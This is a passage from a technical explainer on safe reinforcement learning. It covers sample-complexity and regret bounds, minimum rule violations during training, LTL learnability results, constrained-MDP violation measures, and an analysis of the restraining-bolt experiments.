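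On a grid of 5 by 7 cells with four actions, the table has 140 entries. The three memory states of the laboratory automaton raise this to 420, and three rules with automata of that size raise it to 3,780. The bound grows in proportion, so each such rule triples the experience needed. The discount factor matters far more:

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Q-learning, 420 entries | Best possible method, 420 entries |
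|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |

These figures are for an accuracy ε close to 1, and an accuracy of 0.1 takes 100 times as many samples. The last column uses the third power of 1/(1 − γ), which is the known lower limit for any method. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them reach this limit, but ordinary Q-learning does not. Li and colleagues constructed a task with four states and two actions on which the number of samples Q-learning needs grows with the fourth power. It needs more because its update rule takes the largest of several noisy estimates, which is probably too high, and passes the error on to earlier states.

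The learning rate also matters. The rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the conditions of the convergence theorem, but the bound Li and colleagues list for such rates, from earlier work by Even-Dar and Mansour, contains the factor 2^(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10³⁰¹ for γ = 0.999. The fourth-power result holds for rates that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) in round t, or for a constant rate of about (1 − γ)³ε², which is below one billionth here.

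The calculation can be extended to violations, for example on the grid with γ = 0.999, a reward of 10 for entering the laboratory and a penalty of 20 for entering undisinfected. Because r₀ is now only 0.06, keeping V below 0.05 requires a gap of about 1 point. Rewards run from −10 to 10, so 1 point is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, the formula limits the error in each table entry, not the gap. If every entry is accurate to within ε, the action that looks best can be up to 2ε worse than the true best. An agent can make such a mistake at every step, so its gap can be as large as 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2,000ε. The entries must therefore be accurate to 0.000025, which takes about 7 × 10²³ samples, or about 20 million years on a simulator producing a billion samples a second.

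That figure is for the worst task of this size. An agent can learn far faster on a grid where moves nearly always succeed, because a few tries of each action reveal almost everything. The calculation shows that the theorem can't certify the policy, but the policy may still be good. Testing the finished policy gives a much stronger guarantee for much less work. If 3,000 independent test runs contain no violation, the policy breaks the rule in fewer than 0.1 per cent of runs, with 95 per cent confidence, as long as the test runs resemble the real ones.

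Raising the penalty from 20 to 100 widens the range of rewards from 20 points to 100, so learning the task to the same accuracy in points takes 25 times as many samples. But the gap that keeps V below 0.05 also grows about fivefold, which offsets the wider range, so the number of samples needed to stay within the limit on violations remains about the same. The extra samples are needed for the robot to do its ordinary work as well as before, such as choosing the shorter of two routes.

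### Pooling experience across memory states

A general-purpose algorithm treats the 105 product states as unrelated. It therefore learns how the robot's wheels slip three times, once for each memory state, although they slip in the same way whether or not the robot has disinfected. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid this repetition. A reward machine is an automaton that attaches a reward to each of its transitions, and a bolt's automata with their penalties are similar.

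The algorithm counts how often each action in each cell has led to each neighbouring cell, pooling the counts across memory states. It uses the counts to estimate a range of plausible transition probabilities, then plans as if the most favourable ones in that range were true. It follows the plan until one of its counts has doubled, then plans again. This optimism leads the agent to try actions it has seldom taken, since those might still turn out well.

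Bourel and colleagues measure performance by regret, the reward the best policy would have earned over all of training minus the reward the agent earned. Their regret bound for deterministic automata is lower than that of UCRL2, the general-purpose algorithm they built on, by a factor of Q, the number of memory states. This factor is 3 for the laboratory rule and 27 for three such rules. Over very long training, the advantage shrinks to √Q. It can reach Q² when each event moves the automaton only to a nearby memory state. In their example, the memory states form a ring, and events move the automaton one place clockwise or anticlockwise.

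They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(D·O·A·T) after T steps. Here O is the number of cells, A is the number of actions, and D is the diameter, which is the expected time to travel between the two product states that are farthest apart. The number of memory states affects this bound only through the diameter.

All this requires that the agent can reach every state of the product process from every other state. As with the convergence theorems, the laboratory rule meets this requirement only if restarts count as ordinary transitions, in which case the diameter includes the wait for the run to end.

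*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) instead builds restarts into the problem by using episodes of H steps. It also assumes that the agent knows the automaton, which is reasonable for a bolt because the designer wrote the rule. The leading term of its regret bound is √(H·O·A·T), which does not depend on Q, whereas a general-purpose algorithm on the product process cannot guarantee better than √(H·Q·O·A·T). In the long run, extra rules therefore add almost nothing to the bound. However, the leading term dominates only when T exceeds about H³O³A², which is 7 × 10¹¹ steps for the 5-by-7 grid with episodes of 100 steps.

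When training consists of episodes, dividing the expected regret by the number of episodes gives the average optimality gap of the policies used. If a designer picks one of those policies at random, its expected gap equals this average, and dividing the average by r − r₀ gives an upper bound on the expected violations.

### Rules that no fixed amount of training can secure

A designer might instead drop penalties and discounting and ask the agent to maximise the probability of keeping the rule. For runs that never end, rules are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same operators as LTLf but interprets them over infinite sequences. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that for most LTL formulas no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a number of samples fixed in advance.

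Under their standard, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), the designer chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. Yang and colleagues showed that an algorithm can meet this standard for a formula if and only if the formula has a finite horizon, meaning that the first H steps of any run settle whether it satisfies the formula, for some fixed number H. For example, "stay out of the laboratory for the next two steps" has a finite horizon, but "never enter the laboratory" and "eventually disinfect" do not.

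The proof uses pairs of environments that look the same until something rare happens. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in state g, has two actions, and has to reach state h. In one environment, the first action leads to h with probability p, and the second leads to a dead end, q, with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped.

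An agent that knew which environment it was in could repeat the right action until it reached h, and would succeed with probability 1. But until it has seen at least one move out of g, it has no evidence about which action is right and can only guess. The chance that it sees no such move in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N, and in that case its guess is wrong in at least one of the environments with probability one half or more. To keep the overall failure probability below δ, it needs

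N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples when p is 0.1, about 1,600 when p is 0.001, and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Any number of samples the designer chooses will be too few if p is small enough.

Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every formula without a finite horizon. Such a formula always allows a run that can repeat a loop any number of times without settling whether the formula is satisfied. Staying in the loop forever gives one outcome, but leaving it at any point can still lead to the other. For example, a robot that stays in the corridor forever keeps the laboratory rule, but however long it has been there, it can still break the rule at the next step.

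Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, combining five ways of turning LTL into rewards with three learning methods, including Q-learning and Sarsa. On the pair of environments above, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. A gridworld with sticky cells and traps gave similar results. They describe the growth in samples as exponential, but their values of p were spaced geometrically, and the lower bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/p.

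Each of these algorithms did learn in the end, so the experiments don't show that the algorithms are poor. But someone who doesn't know p can't tell when to stop training.

### Why a limit on episode length helps

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) illustrates the role of time with an example adapted from Alur and colleagues. An agent must stay in its first state forever, and one of its two actions leaves that state with probability p. In the laboratory version, a robot parks at the door with its brake on or off, and with the brake off it has probability p of rolling inside at each step.

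If the robot parks forever, it will certainly roll in at some point, however small p is. If it parks for only 100 steps, the chance is at most 100p, so a danger too rare to notice in training is also too rare to matter much. Suppose the robot tries parking without the brake 30,000 times and sees no movement. The risk over 100 steps can exceed 0.01 only if p exceeds 0.0001, and in that case the chance of seeing no movement in all 30,000 tries is below 5 per cent. This number of tries is enough whatever p is.

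LTLf rules benefit from this whenever the designer caps the length of an episode. With a cap of H steps, the first H steps settle every formula, so every LTLf rule has a finite horizon. For such rules, Yang and colleagues derive a sample bound of the order of

|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε

multiplied by log(1/δ), where |S| is the number of product states. On the 5-by-7 grid with the laboratory automaton, H = 100 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 9 × 10¹³ before the logarithmic factors. That is still far beyond any practical training run, but unlike the lower bound above it does not depend on how rare the important events are.

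Although LTLf traces are finite, this does not help without a cap on their length. In the pair of environments with states g, h and q, suppose a run ends as soon as the agent reaches h or q. If the agent keeps acting, every run then ends with probability 1, and "eventually h" is an LTLf formula. But a run can last any number of steps, and the agent needs as many samples as before to find out which action is right.

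In an intermediate case, episodes have no fixed cap, but the probability of ending at each step is at least some known value. If that value is 0.001, at most about 5 per cent of runs last longer than 3,000 steps, so the designer can treat 3,000 as the cap and accept an extra error of 0.05. If the value is unknown, the designer cannot calculate such a cap.

### Discounting makes learning possible but changes the goal

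A restraining bolt maximises discounted reward rather than the probability of keeping a rule, so Yang and colleagues classify its objective as "LTL-like" and leave its learnability open. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) later gave a general condition that covers it. An objective is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every accuracy ε there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have values within ε of each other. If a computer can also calculate the objective to any desired precision, the learning algorithm is computable too.

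Discounted reward machines meet the condition. If the reward at each step is between −R and R points, the rewards after step H change the discounted total by at most Rγ^H/(1 − γ). With R = 20, this bound falls below 1 point after 51 steps for γ = 0.9, and after about 9,900 steps for γ = 0.999. Yang and colleagues worked out the proof for reward machines. They listed restraining bolts among the finite-horizon objectives to which it should also apply, but did not check each objective individually.

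This result drops the requirement that the number of samples be polynomial. The general construction treats every possible history as a separate state, which gives about 10¹⁰⁹ histories for the grid's 140 state-action pairs over 51 steps. A bolt avoids this because its memory states summarise the relevant history, so the bounds for the product process apply instead.

With discounting, a nearly optimal policy may be a poor one by the original standard. Suppose the robot at the door has a one-in-a-million chance per step of rolling in when its brake is off, the penalty is 20, and γ is 0.999. Leaving the brake off then lowers the expected total by 0.02 points. An agent that has learned to get within 0.02 points of the best total may well leave the brake off, and if it stays parked that way forever, it will break the rule with probability 1.

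Other schemes use discounted rewards designed so that the best policy also maximises the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Yang and colleagues point out that this works only if the discount factors are close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### Guarantees that rely on knowledge of the environment

Another approach, from Perez and colleagues, keeps the original goal but requires the designer to supply a fact about the environment, the ε-recurrence time T. Every run in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps within which a run will, with probability at least 1 − ε, have visited every state of such a set twice, under the slowest policy. For the robot at the door, T grows as p shrinks, so knowing T gives the learner information about p that the impossibility proof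 assumes it lacks.

Given T, the algorithm labels a state-action pair "known" after trying it k times, and assumes that every unknown pair leads straight to success. It repeatedly computes the best policy under that assumption and follows it for T steps, which leads it to try unknown pairs. It stops when its current policy can no longer reach an unknown pair within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within 6ε of the best. The number of steps on which the policy is more than 9ε below the best is at most of the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴.

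Perez and colleagues tested their algorithm on a gridworld with 12 product states, four actions and T = 19, setting ε to 0.05 and δ to 0.1. With these values, their formula for k gives about 71 million tries of each state-action pair to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best probability. The algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. The researchers conclude that k may be larger than necessary, and in a second experiment much smaller values usually sufficed.

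A designer is unlikely to know T but may know p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability. Perez and colleagues give a formula that turns p_min into an upper limit on T. In their gridworld p_min is 0.2, and the formula gives about 22 billion steps, although the true T is 19. The formula assumes that a run might have to pass through all 12 states by the least likely moves, which hardly ever happens in practice.

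*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024; published at ICML 2025) also assumes a known p_min and proves the first regret bound for LTL. Regret is the gap between the best probability of satisfying the formula and the probability under each episode's policy, summed over all K episodes. It grows roughly as √K, so the average gap per episode shrinks towards zero.

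The core of their method handles tasks of the form "reach a goal without first entering a forbidden state". The laboratory task has exactly this form, since the goal is to enter after disinfection and the forbidden event is to enter before it. The algorithm plans optimistically, like that of Bourel and colleagues, and gives each episode a deadline. If the robot enters a forbidden state, the algorithm puts it back at the start and the episode continues. These resets let the algorithm work even if the product process contains sinks. For other LTL formulas, the algorithm first learns which transitions are possible, which requires p_min, and then reduces the formula to a task of the form above.

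Regret is much easier to convert into violations when it is measured as a probability. If the best policy always reaches the laboratory disinfected, a policy with a shortfall of 0.05 enters undisinfected in at most 5 per cent of runs. This conversion doesn't require choosing a penalty and does not depend on Δ or r₀.

On the 5-by-7 grid with the laboratory automaton, if no deadline exceeds 100 steps and δ is 0.05, the leading term of the bound on the average shortfall falls to 0.05 only after about 4 × 10¹³ episodes. The deadlines could be much longer than 100 steps, since their theoretical limit depends on p_min raised to the power of the number of states. For 105 product states and a p_min of 0.05, that power is about 10⁻¹³⁷, so the limit is enormous. Majumdar and colleagues report that in gridworld experiments their algorithm converged in fewer episodes than that of Perez and colleagues.

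## How many violations learning has to involve

The bounds on finite training limit how bad the finished policy can be, but not how often the robot breaks the rule during training. An agent that explores at random breaks it far more often than necessary. But some violations are unavoidable for any agent that starts without knowing which actions are dangerous and has to find the best policy.

### One violation for each untried danger

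Suppose the robot, not yet disinfected, passes a door it has never tried. In one building, the door opens onto a shortcut to the disinfection station. In a second, otherwise identical building, it opens into the laboratory. The robot senses only its position, so it cannot tell the buildings apart until it goes through the door. Until then, it chooses each action with the same probability in both buildings. If it tries the door with probability p in the first building, it also tries it with probability p in the second, where doing so breaks the rule.

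A designer who wants the robot to find the short cut with probability 0.95 must therefore accept a violation with probability at least 0.95 in the other building. The same argument applies to more doors. Suppose a building has 20 untried doors that all lead into the laboratory, and each of 20 variants has a short cut behind a different one of those doors. Until the robot tries door 7, it cannot distinguish the original building from the variant with the short cut behind door 7. To find the short cut with probability 0.95 in every variant, it has to try each door in the original with probability at least 0.95, so the expected number of violations there is at least 19. With k dangerous actions and a permitted failure probability of δ, the minimum expected number is k(1 − δ).

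Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, also conclude that an agent with no knowledge of its environment cannot completely avoid violations. Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem using a similar pair of environments, but their agent may not survive exploring, whereas a robot that restarts after each violation can try the next door.

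The minimum number of violations depends on what the designer asks for and how the agent generalises. A robot that leaves every untried door shut breaks no rule here, but it always takes the long way round. If the robot learns with a table, each door has a separate entry, so it learns nothing about door 8 from a violation at door 7, even if both have the same warning sign.

### When an action breaks the rule only sometimes

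An action may break the rule only by chance, for example when a wheel slips beside the laboratory door. If each try breaks it with probability μ, the chance of seeing no violation in n tries is (1 − μ)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to δ, the agent needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − μ), or about ln(1/δ)/μ for small μ

| μ | Average tries before the danger shows | Tries for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
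| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

In every row, an agent that gives up the action at the first violation commits only one violation, but the number of times it takes the risk grows. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, call this number the exposure. They prove that for a set of separate actions the expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μ over the dangerous ones, however long training lasts. The agent never discards a safe action, because safe actions never produce violations. But without a lower limit on μ, it cannot know when it has found all the dangerous actions.

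Detecting unsafe actions takes more violations when the designer tolerates a small risk. Suppose the designer will accept actions that break the rule up to 5 per cent of the time but wants to exclude any that do so more than 10 per cent of the time. One violation is then not enough to exclude an action, so Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test, which weighs the accumulated evidence after every try and stops when it is strong enough. If the test is allowed to wrongly exclude an acceptable action 5 per cent of the time, their formula gives about 150 tries for an action just over the 10 per cent limit. About 15 of those tries break the rule, compared with one under zero tolerance.

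An agent that learns only from rewards has no such stopping point. In the earlier examples, wrong estimates led to three violations, and constant exploration led to violations in about 14 per cent of episodes. The agent may also keep taking a risky action because the rewards favor it. If a route saves half a point but leads to a violation one time in 100, the average penalty is 0.2 points, so the best policy under those rewards keeps using the route indefinitely.

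### Discarding an action instead of lowering its value

An agent can come much closer to the minimum if it treats a violation as a reason to stop using an action altogether. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, built this into Q-learning. Besides the reward, their agent receives a damage signal d, which is 1 if the step broke a constraint and 0 otherwise. It keeps a second table, B, which starts at 0 everywhere and changes after each step from s to s′:

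B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′)

A harmless step adds log 1, which is 0, and a harmful one adds log 0, which the algorithm treats as minus infinity. Each entry is therefore either 0 or minus infinity, and once it reaches minus infinity it stays there. The agent then removes that action from the ones it can choose in that state, for both random and greedy steps. Because of the last term, if every action in s′ has been removed, the agent also removes the action that led to s′. If it reaches a state with no actions left, it ends the episode before the damage happens.

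The experiment compared 1,000 agents trained with the new algorithm to 1,000 trained with standard Q-learning in a grid maze. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, and bumping into a wall counted as a violation. The shortest path ran through a narrow corridor in which two of the four actions hit a wall. All agents used γ = 0.9, with the exploration rate and learning rate both set to 0.1. To make the comparison fair, the standard agents received a reward of minus infinity for each bump.

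Both groups learned to reach the goal at a similar pace, but the assured agents' cumulative violations levelled off while the standard agents kept hitting walls. The standard agents did so because they sometimes moved at random, not because they lacked information. After one bump, a standard agent's estimate for that action is also minus infinity, so its greedy policy never repeats the mistake. Its random steps can still repeat it, and in the corridor they give it a 5 per cent chance of hitting a wall at every step. In a maze where moves always succeed, an assured agent hits each section of wall at most once from each square.

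A restraining bolt could support the same method without any change to its messages. When the memory-state code changes to 2 ("rule broken"), the agent could permanently remove the action it just took from its options. The size of the penalty would then no longer matter for that action, but a single false alarm from a detector would be enough for a safe action to be removed.

### From the maze to later algorithms

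The 2021 paper on exposure supplied the guarantees that *Assured RL* lacked. It proves that the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair of state and action is at most

(L + 1) · |S| · |A| · log(|S||A| + 1) / ρ

Here ρ is a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities, and L is the longest delay before damage from an unsafe action can appear. The expected exposure has the same bound. For the 420 table entries of the laboratory grid, with ρ = 0.05 and L = 1, the bound is about 100,000 samples. The best possible method for learning the values needs about 420 million samples at γ = 0.99, even for rough accuracy. Learning which actions are forbidden is easier than learning which are best because the agent doesn't have to estimate any averages. The proof assumes a simulator that can start from any pair on request.

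The method also permits only actions that are certain to be safe, which can rule out too much. Suppose the robot's wheels can slip in any direction. Then every cell beside the laboratory door is unsafe, because any action there might take the robot inside. Every cell next to those is unsafe too, since a slip might carry the robot into one of them. By the same reasoning, the algorithm eventually marks the whole corridor as unsafe, and an undisinfected robot that starts there has no permitted action.

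In a second experiment in the same paper, a simulated robot had to cross a square room without touching the walls or an obstacle in the middle. The standard agent's greedy policy reached the goal in 49 of 100 trial runs after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000, while the assured agent succeeded every time. But the assured agent had already spent two million episodes learning where the dangers were, and the comparison leaves out the collisions in those episodes.

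*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the ban by giving each run a damage budget. In its example, an agent earns a reward and suffers one unit of damage each time it goes left, and ends the run by going right. The best plan is to go left until the budget is used up and then go right. A policy based only on the current state can't do this, so the agent needs a counter for the remaining budget, which works like a bolt's automaton. The agent learns the smallest budget that makes each action safe to take. The budget limits the damage in each run of a compliant policy, not the total over training.

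Larger tasks need a neural network instead of a table, but a network can satisfy a rule like "this action is unsafe if it leads to a place where every action is unsafe" by classifying everything as unsafe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, prove that in deterministic environments, every other solution describes a region where the agent can stay safe forever. To help the network avoid the all-unsafe solution, they give it some state-action pairs that they know to be safe.

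The experiment used a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five training runs per method. The new algorithm had significantly fewer failures during training than an established method that discounts future danger. Its final policy was safe in nearly every episode, while the discounted method was fully safe only with cautious settings that allowed little exploration. One simple task is weak evidence, and the lower bound applies to agents without the prior knowledge this one had.

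*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026), from another group, merges the two tables again. The agent estimates how safe its current policy is and uses that estimate as a ceiling on the value it can assign to the task. It updates the safety estimate faster than the task value so that the ceiling keeps up with the changing policy. Tests on continuous control tasks found almost no violations. In theory, the policy stays safe at all times once learning has converged, but this guarantee does not limit the number of violations before then.

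### Violations that cancel on paper

Whether an algorithm has few violations can depend on how its authors count them. Many results concern constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping some other expected total within a limit. Let vₖ be the expected number of violations in episode k and c the number the designer allows per episode. Two common measures of the harm done in K episodes are

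- the cancelling measure: the sum of (vₖ − c)
- the cumulative measure: the sum of max(0, vₖ − c)

In the cancelling measure, an episode with fewer violations than allowed offsets one with more. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this "error cancellations". Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can score zero on this measure while being unsafe in every second episode. Suppose the limit is 0.1 violations per episode, and the robot alternates between a policy that averages 0.2 violations per episode and one that has none. After 1,000 episodes, the cancelling measure is 0 and the cumulative measure is 50. The robot has broken the rule about 100 times, but the cumulative measure excludes the violations that the limit permits.

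This alternation happens in practice. Many algorithms for constrained MDPs adjust the penalty during training, raising it when violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. The policy can then swing back and forth across the limit. A bolt with a fixed penalty makes no such adjustments. The two measures are also identical for a rule that allows no violations, since no episode can have fewer than zero. The choice between them matters once a designer permits a small rate of violations, perhaps because wheels slip and some violations are unavoidable.

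Müller and colleagues proved the first bound on the cumulative measure for an efficient algorithm of this kind that learns in an unknown environment. The bound grows roughly as K^0.93, so 100 times as much training allows about 72 times as much harm. Some later algorithms reduce the growth to √K, which allows 10 times as much harm for the same increase in training, but their convergence guarantees cover an average of the policies used in training and not the final one. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) proves a bound that hardly grows and shows that the final policy converges. Its algorithm aims for stricter compliance than the designer requires and relaxes this safety margin as its estimates improve. This sacrifices some reward, and the bound on the lost reward grows as K^(5/6).

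This result does not cover the strict form of the laboratory rule. Zuo and colleagues assume that some policy commits strictly fewer violations than the limit allows, which leaves room for the margin, but no policy can commit fewer than zero. A designer would have to allow, say, 0.05 violations per run before the theorem could apply.

Even the cumulative measure uses an expected total for each episode, so safe steps can offset a dangerous one in the same episode. Xiong and colleagues study a setting where each state has a cost that the agent observes with noise, and a state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold. They instead add up the excess over the threshold at every step. They give a lower bound of order √(ST) on this sum, where S is the number of states and T the number of steps, and an algorithm that roughly matches it over long training.

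That unlimited growth comes from states only slightly above the threshold, which take a long time to detect from noisy readings. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, as with a yes-or-no violation, the algorithm's total harm stays below a constant of the order of S²AH², where A is the number of actions and H the length of an episode. For 105 product states, four actions and 100 steps, this is about 440 million, far above the minimum of one violation per dangerous action.

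### Knowing where the danger is

The lower bound on violations holds because the robot cannot tell two buildings apart, so any knowledge that distinguishes them lowers the bound. If the robot's moves always succeed, a floor plan that shows which doors lead to the laboratory makes zero violations possible. Each door that the designer marks as dangerous or safe lowers the bound by one.

The choice is harder when the designer has only partial knowledge of the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Its method estimates the probabilities during training and uses them to update a shield. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A cautious shield blocks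 the action, which may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the action to be acceptable. An optimistic shield allows it, even though the true risk may be 30 per cent.

### Restricting exploration without losing the optimum

Blocking an action throughout training can keep the agent from finding a good policy, because the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) avoids this by making the choice to block an action depend on how the agent reached the state. A supervisor, an automaton that reads the agent's past actions, may forbid an action on one visit to a state and permit it on the next.

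Chen illustrates this on a 4-by-4 grid. Under the rule "never move right twice in a row", the agent can still try every action in a certain cell, because it can move right from there if it came from below. Under the rule "move right only directly after moving up twice", it can never move right in the two lowest rows, so those entries in its table stay empty and it may miss the best policy. Chen gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a rule to preserve the optimum. Checking this condition requires a known, deterministic environment, although the supervisor itself can run without a model.

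The laboratory rule seems well suited to this approach. The robot may enter after disinfecting but not before, so it can learn the value of entering without ever breaking the rule. However, a designer would first have to translate the rule into sequences of actions, which requires a map. Chen also preserves the optimum of the original task, which does not include the rule. The robot's table would list a value of 10 for "enter" at the door whether or not it had disinfected, so the supervisor would have to remain in place after training. A bolt, by contrast, is meant to produce a policy that follows the rule without a supervisor.

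### Learning the penalty from a permitted entry

If the agent knows the automaton, it can learn the penalty for a violation without committing one. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to speed up learning. After every real step, the agent computes what the automaton would have done from each of its other memory states and also updates the table for those cases.

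Suppose the robot enters the laboratory after disinfecting and earns 10 points. The reading is "*lab* only". From "not yet disinfected", the same reading would have led to "rule broken" and a penalty of 20, for a total of −10. The agent therefore updates its estimates for entering both disinfected and undisinfected. With α = 0.1, three permitted entries lower the estimate for entering undisinfected from 10 to about 4.6, as three violations did before.

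The same method works in the example of the 20 doors. A robot that already knows one safe way to the disinfection station can disinfect first and then try every door. It can then use the automaton to work out what would have happened at each door without disinfecting, so the minimum number of violations falls to zero. This does not work for a rule such as "never enter the laboratory", because no memory state makes entry legal.

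These counterfactual updates are correct only if the robot's movements and the detectors' readings do not depend on the memory state. For example, if the door stays locked to anyone who has not disinfected, the agent will learn to avoid an entry it could not have made. The updates also do not prevent accidental entries during exploration, so the agent would still have to discard any action that would cause one.

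A restraining bolt in its original form rules out such updates because it hides the automaton from the agent. When the robot enters after disinfecting, the bolt sends code 1 and the corresponding reward. To update the entry for code 0 as well, the agent would need the code and reward that the bolt would have sent if the code had been 0 before the robot entered. It cannot work these out because it has neither the propositions nor the transition table. The bolt has both, so a modified version could send the results for all three memory states after each step. The agent would still not need to detect the propositions itself, but its learning algorithm would have to accept several experiences per action.

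## What the restraining bolt experiments recorded about training

Theory gives a minimum number of violations for learning, but only experiments can show how far an agent with a restraining bolt exceeds it. In the main bolt experiments, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) and Neufeld and colleagues (2024, 2025) reported rewards, scores and the routes of finished policies, but not how often their agents broke the rules while learning. Several of their design choices also make that number hard to estimate afterwards.

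### Scores without exploration

De Giacomo and colleagues published results for one video game and two robot tasks, all simulated. In the game, Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and the bolt required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. In Sapientino, an educational game, a small robot on a 5-by-7 grid visits coloured cells in a set order and beeps at each one. In the other robot task, the party robot had two guests to serve.

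For each task in the restraining bolt experiments, the researchers plotted the average reward during training and a score for the best policy found so far. In Breakout, the score was the number of columns cleared in the right order. The agent explored on 20 per cent of its steps while learning, but the scores came from runs without exploration, so they leave out every violation that exploration caused.

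A rough calculation for Sapientino shows how many violations the plotted score can hide. One version of the rule requires 14 visits, two for each of seven colours. Suppose the robot chooses among four moves and a beep, any stray beep breaks the rule, and the greedy policy is already perfect, so the plotted score is a perfect 14. With ε = 0.2, the robot beeps by accident on 4 per cent of the steps on which it should move. If each cell were only one move from the next, the robot would need 13 moves and would break the rule in 41 per cent of training episodes. If the cells were three moves apart on average, it would break the rule in about 80 per cent.

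De Giacomo and colleagues remark that the trend of their solutions is not sensitive to ε and the other parameters. The number of violations during training does depend on these parameters. With ε = 0.02, the 80 per cent in this example would drop to about 14 per cent, and the final score would be the same.

The other two settings, 100-step Sarsa and a discount factor of γ = 0.999, probably helped the agent learn from its violations. Each Sarsa update includes the rewards from 100 steps, so a penalty can affect the estimates for actions taken long before the violation. With γ = 0.999, a penalty 100 steps away keeps 90 per cent of its size. Without a count of violations, nobody can tell how much either setting helped.

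The plots of average reward don't show how often the agent broke the rule. They combine the task's rewards with the bolt's, and the bolt gave part of its reward early, as the automaton moved closer to acceptance. De Giacomo and colleagues left out the details of this reward shaping for lack of space. A low average could mean that the agent broke the rule or that it ran out of time before finishing.

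The scores have the same ambiguity because the rules in these experiments were mostly tasks to complete. An agent that has cleared three columns correctly may have then hit a brick in the wrong column or missed the ball. For the party robot, a score of 4 means that both guests have received a drink and a snack, but it does not separately record whether the robot served alcohol to a minor along the way.

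### Time limits and restarts

Each experiment stopped at a time limit, from three minutes for the party robot to an hour for the harder versions of Breakout and Sapientino. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the limits so that the agent would always find a policy consistent with the rule, though not necessarily the best one. The party robot found such a policy after about a minute.

Every experiment ended with a compliant policy, but because of this choice, that result is little evidence of how reliably a bolt works. It shows that compliance was achievable on these tasks within an hour of computing. A designer with a new task would not know in advance where to set the limit.

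The software also restarted the episode when the automaton reached a state in which the formula was satisfied, when it reached a failure state from which no formula could still be satisfied, or when the agent used up its allowed number of actions. The agent could therefore commit at most one unrecoverable violation per episode when there was a single rule, but with several rules it might commit one for each, since the episode continued as long as at least one rule could still be satisfied.

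This cap applies to each episode, not to training as a whole. Suppose an agent always breaks the rule at its tenth step, and a full episode lasts 100 steps. Without restarts, 10,000 steps of training contain 100 episodes and 100 unrecoverable violations, but restarting after each violation raises both numbers to 1,000. The extra practice at the point where it goes wrong helps the agent learn, but in a real laboratory it would also contaminate the room ten times as often.

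With restarts, the agent does not have to learn what to do after a violation. In the laboratory example, it would not have to fill in the 80 table entries for the memory state "rule broken", and the simulator would not have to model a contaminated laboratory.

The first restart condition doesn't suit every rule. The laboratory automaton starts in an accepting state, so the condition, taken literally, would end every episode at its first step. A designer could avoid this by adding the task to the formula, which would then require the robot to enter the laboratory at some point and to disinfect first. The published tasks already had this form.

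### Resetting the automaton after a violation

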